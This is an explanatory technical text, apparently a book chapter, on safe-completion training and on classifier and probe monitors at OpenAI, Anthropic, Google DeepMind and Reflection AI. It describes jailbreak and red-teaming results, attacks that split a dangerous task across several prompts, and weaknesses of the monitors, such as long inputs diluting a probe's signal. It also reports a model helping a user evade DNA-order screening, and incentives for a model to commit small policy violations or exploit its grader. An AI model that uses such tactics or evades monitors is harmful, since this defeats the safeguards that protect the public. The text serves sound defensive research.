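The first stage of training closely follows deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from example answers that reason about the policy's text. The main change is that the instruction used to produce those examples gives the model three options, rather than only the choice to comply or refuse.

| Response mode | When the model should use it | What it does |
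|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | Answers in full |
| Safe completion | The policy restricts the content but does not forbid it outright | Gives general guidance without operational detail |
| Refusal with redirection | The model cannot safely fulfil even part of the request | Declines, briefly explains why and offers alternatives |

In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The chain of thought identifies this as a request for help with theft. The answer declines, explains that hiding goods and leaving with them is illegal, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

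The last two modes can be hard to tell apart. In the fireworks case, GPT-5 concluded in its chain of thought that it had to refuse politely. Its answer began with an apology but also included general guidance that a hobbyist could use.

The novelist's chapter about Mara and her bomb would call for a safe completion.

### Scoring helpfulness and safety together

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and two reward models score each one. The safety score *s* is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy and 0 if it clearly or severely violates it. Minor and borderline violations get a score in between. The helpfulness score *h* also runs from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

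r = h · s

Direct helpfulness is how well an answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it supports the user's wellbeing and wider goals, for instance by suggesting a safe alternative or explaining a refusal clearly. The reward model combines the two into a single score, which is high if the answer does well on either. When the policy rules out a direct answer, the model being trained can still increase its reward by making its refusal more useful.

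Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, an answer that scores 0 for safety gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. The rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues added the scores instead, so a very helpful answer could make up for a violation unless the rules had enough weight.

### From instructions to meaningful facilitation

The safety score depends on what the policy counts as a violation, and OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour as part of the project. The old test looked at what the prompt asked for. Yuan and colleagues think this was appropriate for early models such as the original GPT-4, which didn't reason before answering, but too crude for newer ones.

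The new standard is "meaningful facilitation", meaning an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can count if they are specific enough. General information is usually acceptable. For example, if someone asks which methods car thieves find most effective, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods.

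The user's intent now matters only when they openly state a plan to cause harm, such as blowing up a building. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow, so two requests for the same information can still get different answers. But a user who hides a harmful purpose should get an overview at most, whereas o3 could give them the full instructions.

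### When a small violation pays

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question, one that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The model could answer in four ways, to which we assign these invented scores.

| Answer | Safety *s* | Helpfulness *h* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Full answer with harmful detail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe overview | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
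| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The safe overview receives six times the reward of the bare refusal, and the harmful answer receives none. But the highest reward goes to an answer that violates the policy. Yuan and colleagues call the penalty for violations a "safety constraint" in their announcement of the method. A constraint in mathematics is normally a limit that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing, but multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores allows enough helpfulness to make up for some loss of safety.

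How often this happens depends on how heavily the reward model penalizes small violations. The fourth answer earns more than the safe overview only if its safety score is above 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A safety score of 0.4 instead of 0.7 would lower its reward to 0.36.

The same point applies to gradual changes in detail. Suppose that a safe answer can reach a helpfulness of 0.6, and that each further gain in helpfulness reduces the safety score by *k* times as much. Beyond 0.6, the reward is

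r = h · (1 − k(h − 0.6))

At *h* = 0.6, the reward rises with extra detail if *k* is below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With *k* at 1, the best answer scores 0.8 on both helpfulness and safety, for a reward of 0.64. With *k* at 2, any extra detail lowers the reward, so the best answer stays within the policy.

A strict constraint would give zero reward to every answer with a safety score below 1. This would remove the incentive for small violations, but an answer that revealed slightly too much would get the same reward as a complete recipe. If every answer the model tried violated the policy, it could not learn from the rewards which were less harmful. A harmless answer would also get zero reward if an overcautious reward model scored it 0.95.

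The incentive to violate the policy is strongest when the safe answer is much less useful than the full one. Leaving the recipe out of Mara's chapter might reduce its helpfulness only from 1 to 0.9, so a version with the recipe would earn more only if its safety score were above 0.9. The fireworks request is for specific numbers, so leaving them out would reduce helpfulness much more. If the best safe answer has a helpfulness of 0.4, a full answer would earn more with any safety score above 0.4.

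Useful alternatives also reduce the benefit of exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model mistakes a fully harmful answer for a safe one with probability *q*, so the answer's expected reward is *q*. If the only alternative is a bare refusal, the harmful answer earns more on average when *q* is above 10%. If the model can give the safe overview instead, *q* would have to be above 60%. Indirect helpfulness can therefore make the model safer as well as more pleasant to use.

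### OpenAI's experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. For a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training data, but one learned to refuse or comply and the other had safe-completion training. The second pair was two released models, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5.

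The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on safety-related subjects. Around two-thirds concerned illicit activity, and the rest involved hateful, erotic, or sensitive personal or political content. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model judged whether each answer complied with the policy and sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious.

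In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other two groups of prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three groups, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled result is better evidence for the method because GPT-5 also differed from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability.

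Safe-completion training also made the safe answers more helpful. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts. Some of this gain comes from how the scores are defined. A plain refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3. The model could therefore gain a point on a malicious request just by adding safety advice to a refusal. That advice may be worthwhile for someone in distress, but it doesn't help with the task.

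Another automated grader, which did not have the policy, rated unsafe answers by the severity and likelihood of the harm they could cause. In both pairs, a smaller share of the unsafe answers from the model with safe-completion training were rated moderate or high. Yuan and colleagues describe these models as failing "softer", because they tended to leave out some of the detail when they broke a rule.

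A repeat of the test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. The controlled models were about equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. Among unsafe answers, the share that could cause moderate or high harm was 42.7% for o3 and 14.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the proportional drop was even larger when measured across all answers.

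Human reviewers then compared pairs of answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers assessed each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
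| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Safe-completion training reduced the share of answers in the lowest safety category by a third in the controlled pair, and GPT-5 gave half as many such answers as o3. Reviewers also preferred the newer approach when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Because people and automated graders agreed, the results are unlikely to have come only from a quirk in OpenAI's graders. Even so, reviewers judged about one in ten answers from the improved models unsafe.

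### What the experiments could not show

In one category of the controlled experiment, malicious prompts about illicit activity, the model with safe-completion training gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the refusal-trained model. Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably low in severity. The reward could have caused the increase, because training gives partial credit for a small violation while the test counts it as a failure, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

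The controlled comparison also changed both the example answers and the reward, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Training with the three response modes but without the product might have brought much of the benefit. The researchers did not compare the product with a strict constraint.

Most of the measurements used language models as graders, which may have missed the same errors as the reward model used in training. The human evaluation partly addresses this, but OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, so many may have lacked the expertise to judge technical answers.

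The larger gap is that nobody studied the new model's weaknesses and kept adjusting a prompt until it failed. The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, including some from users with bad intentions. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often begin with a legitimate-sounding pretext and push the model from general discussion towards specifics. Their reward should discourage the model from giving those specifics, but the experiments do not measure how well it resists this tactic.

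The prompt categories also did not include graphic violence or creative writing, so the results do not show whether the model would describe Mara's injury in full or make the scene vague along with the recipe.

### Safe completions in later OpenAI models

OpenAI trained both the fast and the reasoning versions of GPT-5 with safe completions. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations resembling real use, the fast version did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about violent and non-violent crime. OpenAI credits safe-completion training for this because it helps the model handle unclear intent. But the fast version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Researchers who read the sexual exploitation failures found that the responses broke the policy but were low in severity.

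The results were less favourable on known jailbreaks. The fast version was slightly less safe than GPT-4o in three of four categories and slightly safer in the fourth. On prompts about non-violent crime, for instance, it gave acceptable answers 93.4% of the time, versus 93.7% for GPT-4o. The reasoning version scored a little higher than o3 in every category, but o3 already scored at least 98.5%, which left little room for improvement. Judging answers by their content during training does not by itself seem to make a model much harder to jailbreak.

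A test with human attackers found a clearer improvement. OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security to seek help with planning violent attacks. They compared answers from GPT-5's reasoning version and o3 without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. OpenAI attributes the difference partly to safe-completion training and partly to how much detail the answers contained. Because the figure is only a comparison, it does not show how often GPT-5's answers would have helped an attacker.

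OpenAI kept the approach. According to the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 had largely the same safeguards as GPT-5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) used "safe completion rate" as its main measure of how the model handled difficult prompts. This rate is the share of cases in which neither the model's answer nor its actions broke the safety policy. A bare refusal counts as a success, although the training method was meant to discourage bare refusals. OpenAI therefore measures unnecessary refusals separately, and reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

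The method has also spread beyond written answers to the actions of agents, which are models that can use software to carry out tasks. An agent's actions can do harm even if its final message is harmless, so OpenAI tests whether Astra's actions in such tasks are safe. It also trains Astra to apply stricter limits, including on graphic violence, when a user is or probably is under 18.

In addition to safe-completion training, OpenAI trained the model to withstand adversarial prompts generated by automated attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacks aimed at earlier models, so those models' scores do not represent normal use. The gap still suggests that safe-completion training had left considerable room for improvement against deliberate attacks.

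OpenAI also gave more weight again to judgments about the user. When its systems flag a user as potentially high-risk, Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. A safe overview may be reasonable for a stranger, but less so for someone whose earlier behaviour suggests a harmful purpose.

### How safe is a general answer?

Safe-completion training assumes that a model can often remove the danger from an answer by making it less specific. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They created 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of a request, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Because the task stayed the same within each set, they could check whether a model adjusted its help to the user's apparent purpose.

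Their score for each answer resembles OpenAI's reward. It multiplies helpfulness by safety, but safety can only be 0 or 1, so an unsafe answer always scores zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.56, and the average for all the models was 0.42. The highest possible average is well below 1 because a model can offer only limited safe help with a malicious request. On dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63, again the highest.

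The researchers then sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Plain refusals were too rare to include.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Specific help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe about as often as direct ones. A general explanation can leave out every step of a procedure but still identify a weak point or explain why an approach works. Answers were much safer when the model replaced the risky task with a safer one and gave specific help with it. Safety was also less consistent for explanation and troubleshooting tasks than for planning tasks, perhaps because a request for a plan is more obviously dangerous.

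These figures do not prove that changing the task made the answers safer, because the models chose how to respond and may have found safer alternatives mainly for the easier prompts. Uppaal and colleagues also graded harm in general rather than violations of OpenAI's policy, which explicitly allows many overviews. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how much general information a model should provide. But if a general answer can be as useful to an attacker as the grader believed, an answer should not get a high safety score just because it lacks detail.

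The safety of the models' answers also still depended on how a prompt was worded. For each task, the researchers tested five versions of the dual-use prompt that had the same meaning. On average, the models answered all five safely for 53% of the tasks, all five unsafely for 21%, and some safely and others unsafely for the other 25%. The fireworks pair had shown the same weakness in o3. The new test shows that the weakness persisted in 2026, but it can't show whether safe-completion training had reduced it, because it did not compare models before and after the training.

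GPT-5.4 was relatively good at staying safe across the benign, dual-use and malicious versions of a task. Its average safety was about the same as that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, but it was more likely to answer all three versions safely. Average safety doesn't show how unsafe answers are spread across tasks. A model that gives one unsafe answer in every set of three has an average safety of 67% but no fully safe sets. A model that gives three unsafe answers in a third of the sets and none in the rest has the same average, but two-thirds of its sets are fully safe.

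To find out why models gave unsafe answers, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the prompts it had failed on and asked which response would be appropriate: an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models often chose the unrestricted answer, which suggests that they had not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recognised that it should limit its answer or refuse, but it had included unsafe detail when answering the same prompts. The researchers consider this consistent with its safe-completion training. Teaching the model the policy may have been easier than getting it to follow the policy throughout a long, helpful answer.

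The test has weaknesses. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, so they may not resemble what people would ask, and they may be unusually easy or hard for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. When the researchers checked the grader on 120 answers from another model, its harm ratings for dual-use prompts differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between people. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but grading errors are less likely to explain a gap as wide as 58% to 19%.

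### A safer task that still helped

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which switching to a safer task did not solve the problem. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, received early access to several versions of the model in October 2026. One of its tests measures whether an agent will help a user evade the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders.

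With OpenAI's external biology classifiers turned off, the first version refused only 2.1% of these requests. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some cases, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one but still helped evade the checks. This reduced the immediate danger, but SecureBio warned that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

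This behaviour resembles the answers that did best in the test by Uppaal and colleagues, because the model reframed a risky request as a safer task. But the model replaced only the material, and most of the danger lay in the method. A reward model that checked for dangerous sequences could give such an answer a high safety score, while one that accounted for how a user could reuse the method would give it a low one. SecureBio does not say what caused the behaviour, so safe-completion training may not have contributed to it.

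After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version in early November, which refused every request in the test even when the classifiers were off. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused them all from the start. The public therefore never had access to the version that failed. SecureBio still considered the model's own refusals important, because an attacker might get past the classifiers and because OpenAI could turn the classifiers off for trusted users.

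### Harm spread over several answers

An attacker can also divide a dangerous task into questions that each seem harmless. Suppose a task needs five pieces of information, and the model provides one in each of five answers. If each answer scores 0.95 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, it receives a reward of about 0.86, well above the 0.60 for the safe overview in the earlier example. But a reward model that considered all five answers together might give them a safety score of zero.

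Refusal training has this weakness too, since a model may have no reason to refuse any of the five questions. Safe-completion training could make it worse by encouraging the model to answer partially where it would previously have refused. The standard of meaningful facilitation is also hard to apply here, because each answer may lower the barrier to harm only slightly even if the full set lowers it a lot.

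Combining several permitted answers does not always produce dangerous information. Ten general overviews of a subject may mostly repeat one another, and combining them will not supply a measurement that they all omit. The attacker must also know which questions to ask and how to fit the answers together, which is difficult for a novice. The risk is greater when the attacker asks for a different specific detail each time and each detail has an innocent use.

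A model's ability to counter this depends on the text it has access to. Within one conversation, it can take earlier questions into account when answering the next. OpenAI reports that Microsoft's red team found the reasoning version of GPT-5 highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, but that attacks tailored to the model and spread over several messages occasionally worked. These tailored attacks took a lot of effort, and their results were generally of moderate severity.

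By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was testing models on conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message revealed the user's possible intent. It reports that Astra improved significantly on earlier models. In a separate test, automated attackers could adapt to the model's answers over several messages, and the model passed only if it avoided unsafe help in every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test.

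These tests reflect the problem better than single prompts do, but a model that recognises a harmful purpose may still miss that harmless answers are dangerous in combination. A careful attacker may never reveal a purpose, and may ask each question in a new conversation. In that case, the model can't connect the questions unless another part of the system links them. OpenAI has built a safeguard for this, called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's different conversations.

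## Classifiers that read the whole conversation, 2025 to 2026

Developers often supplement a model's own training with external classifiers where a detailed answer could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic published a design for these classifiers in January 2025 and a successor that needs much less computation a year later. Both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a far narrower subject than most content policies cover. The 2025 classifiers evaluated the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, while the 2026 ones evaluate them together.

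### From a written list to training data

For the injury filter, Redwood paid people to label the snippets. Sharma and colleagues instead had language models generate the training data from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Their constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with making, purifying or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, but permits high-school chemistry, the properties of household products and dozens of other ordinary subjects. Anthropic gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

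A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests for the categories on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers added variety by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they added harmless text from contractors. If someone finds a new kind of attack, or the policy changes, developers can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for human labels.

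Training on examples from the list of permitted subjects improved robustness by more than 40% when the researchers limited false positives. They explain that the classifier learns from these examples where harmless content ends. If it gives ordinary chemistry low scores, developers can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

By the time the output classifier stops an answer, the user may already have seen too much of it. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, this happened with 1.17% of them.

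### Two versions with different results

Anthropic had people attack a prototype, then ran automated attacks on an improved version. Readers can easily combine the best figures from the two tests by mistake.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 generated jailbreaks |
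| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
| Effect on ordinary use | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations |
| Added compute | High | 23.7% |

Participants in the prototype test were offered up to $15,000 to find one way of prompting that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that gained points for loosely related detail.

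This result showed only that strong resistance was possible in a system that also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It refused about 19 extra conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that Anthropic says was not statistically significant. But its main robustness figure came from attacks that a program had prepared in advance and could not adjust.

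Despite their low overall refusal rate, the improved classifiers blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of those in an easier exam. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, so the researchers attribute the problem to limited understanding of technical text. The injury filter had also failed partly because it misinterpreted its input.

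In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model protected by classifiers to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions on chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. Participants had an automatic grader that rated whether each answer was detailed enough, which no real attacker would have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, although in normal operation it could have updated them after noticing an attack.

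### Judging the prompt and the answer together

A prompt and its answer can each look harmless to separate classifiers even when the two together are clearly dangerous. Dinan and colleagues found a similar problem in 2019 with insults that made sense only in light of the previous line. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separation between classifiers in the 2025 design, so they replaced both with a single exchange classifier that judges the prompt and answer together.

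An exchange classifier first evaluates the prompt alone. As the generator produces an answer, the classifier evaluates the prompt and the partial answer together after each batch of tokens. It stores its earlier computations so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again each time. The researchers did not need a new training method because their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it the answer.

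The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. It used a larger model for both the prompt and the answer, while the old output classifier was a small model.

### A cheap classifier before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Only the larger classifier can block an answer.

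Suppose the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The smaller one is about a third of the size and passes on around 10% of traffic, so the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

with 77% of the cost coming from the smaller classifier. Anthropic measured a larger saving than this, a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier. Updating the larger classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two.

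The system blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. If the smaller classifier flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger one flags 95% of those, the system catches 93.1%. If the smaller classifier flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the larger one flags 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.1%. The smaller classifier can therefore use a very low threshold. Anthropic set it low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks from its internal tests.

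### Reusing the generator's activations

The cascade still needed a separate language model to process every conversation. But the generator has already processed it, and its activations contain information about what the text means. A linear probe uses these numbers directly. At token *t* it calculates

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

where *ψ_t* is the list of activations, *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Training sets *W* and *b*. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b*, which gives a score *z_t*. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts the score into a probability of harm. A score of −4 becomes about 2%, a score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 4 becomes about 98%.

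This takes very little computation. In an example from the paper, a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A score for one token can be misleading, since an alarming word may appear in a harmless sentence. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens:

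z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability above 99.9%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is also 2, a probability of 88%, so averaging preserves a steady signal. After training, the researchers switched to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

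### Why a harmless opening should not be penalised

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Suppose two versions of the novelist's chapter begin with the same words, "Mara laid her tools on the bench." One continues with a working bomb recipe and is labeled "harmful", while the other describes the rain on the shed roof and is labeled "harmless".

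The opening is harmless in both versions, but ordinary training would use it once as an example of harm and once as an example of harmlessness. The probe has no way to tell which version it is in, so the best it could do is give the opening a probability of 50%. It would then be suspicious of Mara's tools before anything dangerous appeared. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting the errors:

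L = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here *y* is the label, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, −ln *p* on a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − *p*) on a harmless one. The weights *w_t* add up to 1 and are larger for tokens with higher scores. The constant *τ*, which was 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores.

Suppose the harmful version has only four tokens. The probe correctly scores the three in the opening at −4 each and the one in the recipe at 4.

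| Token | Score | Penalty under the label "harmful" | Equal weight | Weight in the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three opening tokens | −4 | 4.02 | 25% | 0.03% |
| The recipe token | 4 | 0.02 | 25% | 99.9% |

With equal weights, the total loss is about 3.0, and training pushes the probe to score the opening as dangerous. The new weights reduce the loss to 0.02, so the probe is barely penalized for correctly scoring the opening as harmless. Missing the recipe is still penalized, because if the probe scored all four tokens at −4, their weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.0.

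In the harmless version, the same rule penalizes false alarms heavily. If three tokens score −4 and one wrongly scores 4, the loss is about 4.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. This suits a system that stops an answer as soon as the score is too high, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it the most. The best probe used activations from every layer and missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

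Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores. However, the tests used recorded attacks on other systems, so nobody had designed them to fool the probe.

Anthropic's final system uses the probe to screen all traffic. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier and then combines the two scores:

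z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

### Long inputs and the place where harm occurs

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to classify because they can closely resemble ordinary programming and security work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that long inputs were a major problem. Some of their test prompts hid a harmful request in about 900,000 tokens of code. When a probe averages its scores over an input that long, 100 suspicious tokens barely change the result.

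| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole input | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Using the highest running average solved missed attacks but caused many false alarms, because a long input gives the probe more chances to be wrong. That probe had been trained on plain averages, without Anthropic's weighted loss. The probe Google selected learns which tokens matter most, averages their scores within windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. It handled long inputs well after training only on short ones.

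Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that sent the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margins of error overlapped. Google has deployed probes based on this research. The results in the last column of the table are less encouraging, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

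In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI returned to the problem of labels that cover a whole exchange. They trained a probe on more than a million short chunks of conversation, each labeled separately by a language model. With such labels, only the recipe in Mara's chapter would count as harmful, so the probe learns directly where the harm is instead of inferring it by comparing whole chapters. They kept a version of Anthropic's weighting within each chunk, and their probe also carries information forward from earlier messages.

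With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. Chunk labels helped the probe locate harm within a conversation, but whole-conversation labels were better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. On isolated requests, language models did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare.

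Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had found against Reflection's model. The probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. This was another static test, because the attacker had received no feedback from the probe.

### How Anthropic counts a successful attack

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems: their own version of the 2025 design, the exchange classifier, the cascade of two classifiers, and the final system with the probe. They gave participants eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for a single method that would get the system to answer all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

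To grade the answers, Anthropic asked a model without safeguards each question, then used a language model to list the key information in its answers. An attacker's answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score on that list. The researchers defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, so an attack didn't have to be a universal jailbreak to qualify.

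Some campaigns were much larger than others, so the researchers divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They left out participants whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since these people may have been using the free access for something else. The table adds 95% intervals, which assume that every query had the same small, independent chance of leading to a finding.

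| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Relative compute cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

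The reduction in cost is large and convincing, but the size of the improvement in refusals depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from a different set of classifiers and a small sample of conversations. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade. A 0.05% rate means stopping 500 of every million requests, including any real attacks among them.

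### Whether the counts support the ranking

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. With so few findings, the order could easily be due to chance. All four intervals overlap, and the final system's interval includes the measured rates of the other three.

The comparison between the oldest and newest designs shows how weak the evidence is. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the final system had one. If the two were equally robust, the final system would have one or none of the 14 findings about 15% of the time, a one-sided p-value of 0.15, which is well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Without that single finding, the p-value would have been 0.04, so whether the difference looks significant depends on one finding. A test twice as long with two findings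 would have given a p-value of about 0.05.

Pooling the three newer systems gives a clearer result. Together they had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the old system's rate, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. Because all three judge the prompt and answer together, this is modest evidence that doing so helps. The evidence is weaker than it appears because the choice to pool the systems was made after the results were known. The pooled result also doesn't show which of the three is best.

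Besides chance, changes to the test make it hard to compare the exchange classifier with the cascade. Anthropic replaced four of the eight target questions, and questions can differ widely in difficulty. In the 2025 prototype test, the easiest question had more than 30 successful reports and the hardest had four. Anthropic also raised the top reward and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. This could have led participants to abandon partial attacks that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

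Other changes could have made attacks easier. Anthropic gave participants the old questions and their grading lists to practise with. It also stopped charging queries against a limited credit, which could have led people to send more queries for each serious attempt and so lowered the measured rate. The systems protected different versions of Claude, which the researchers argue matters little because the classifiers provide most of the robustness. However, the final system's probe depends on the activations of the model it protects.

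Queries are not independent trials either. A participant may use thousands of them to develop one attack, or turn one discovery into several similar attacks, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

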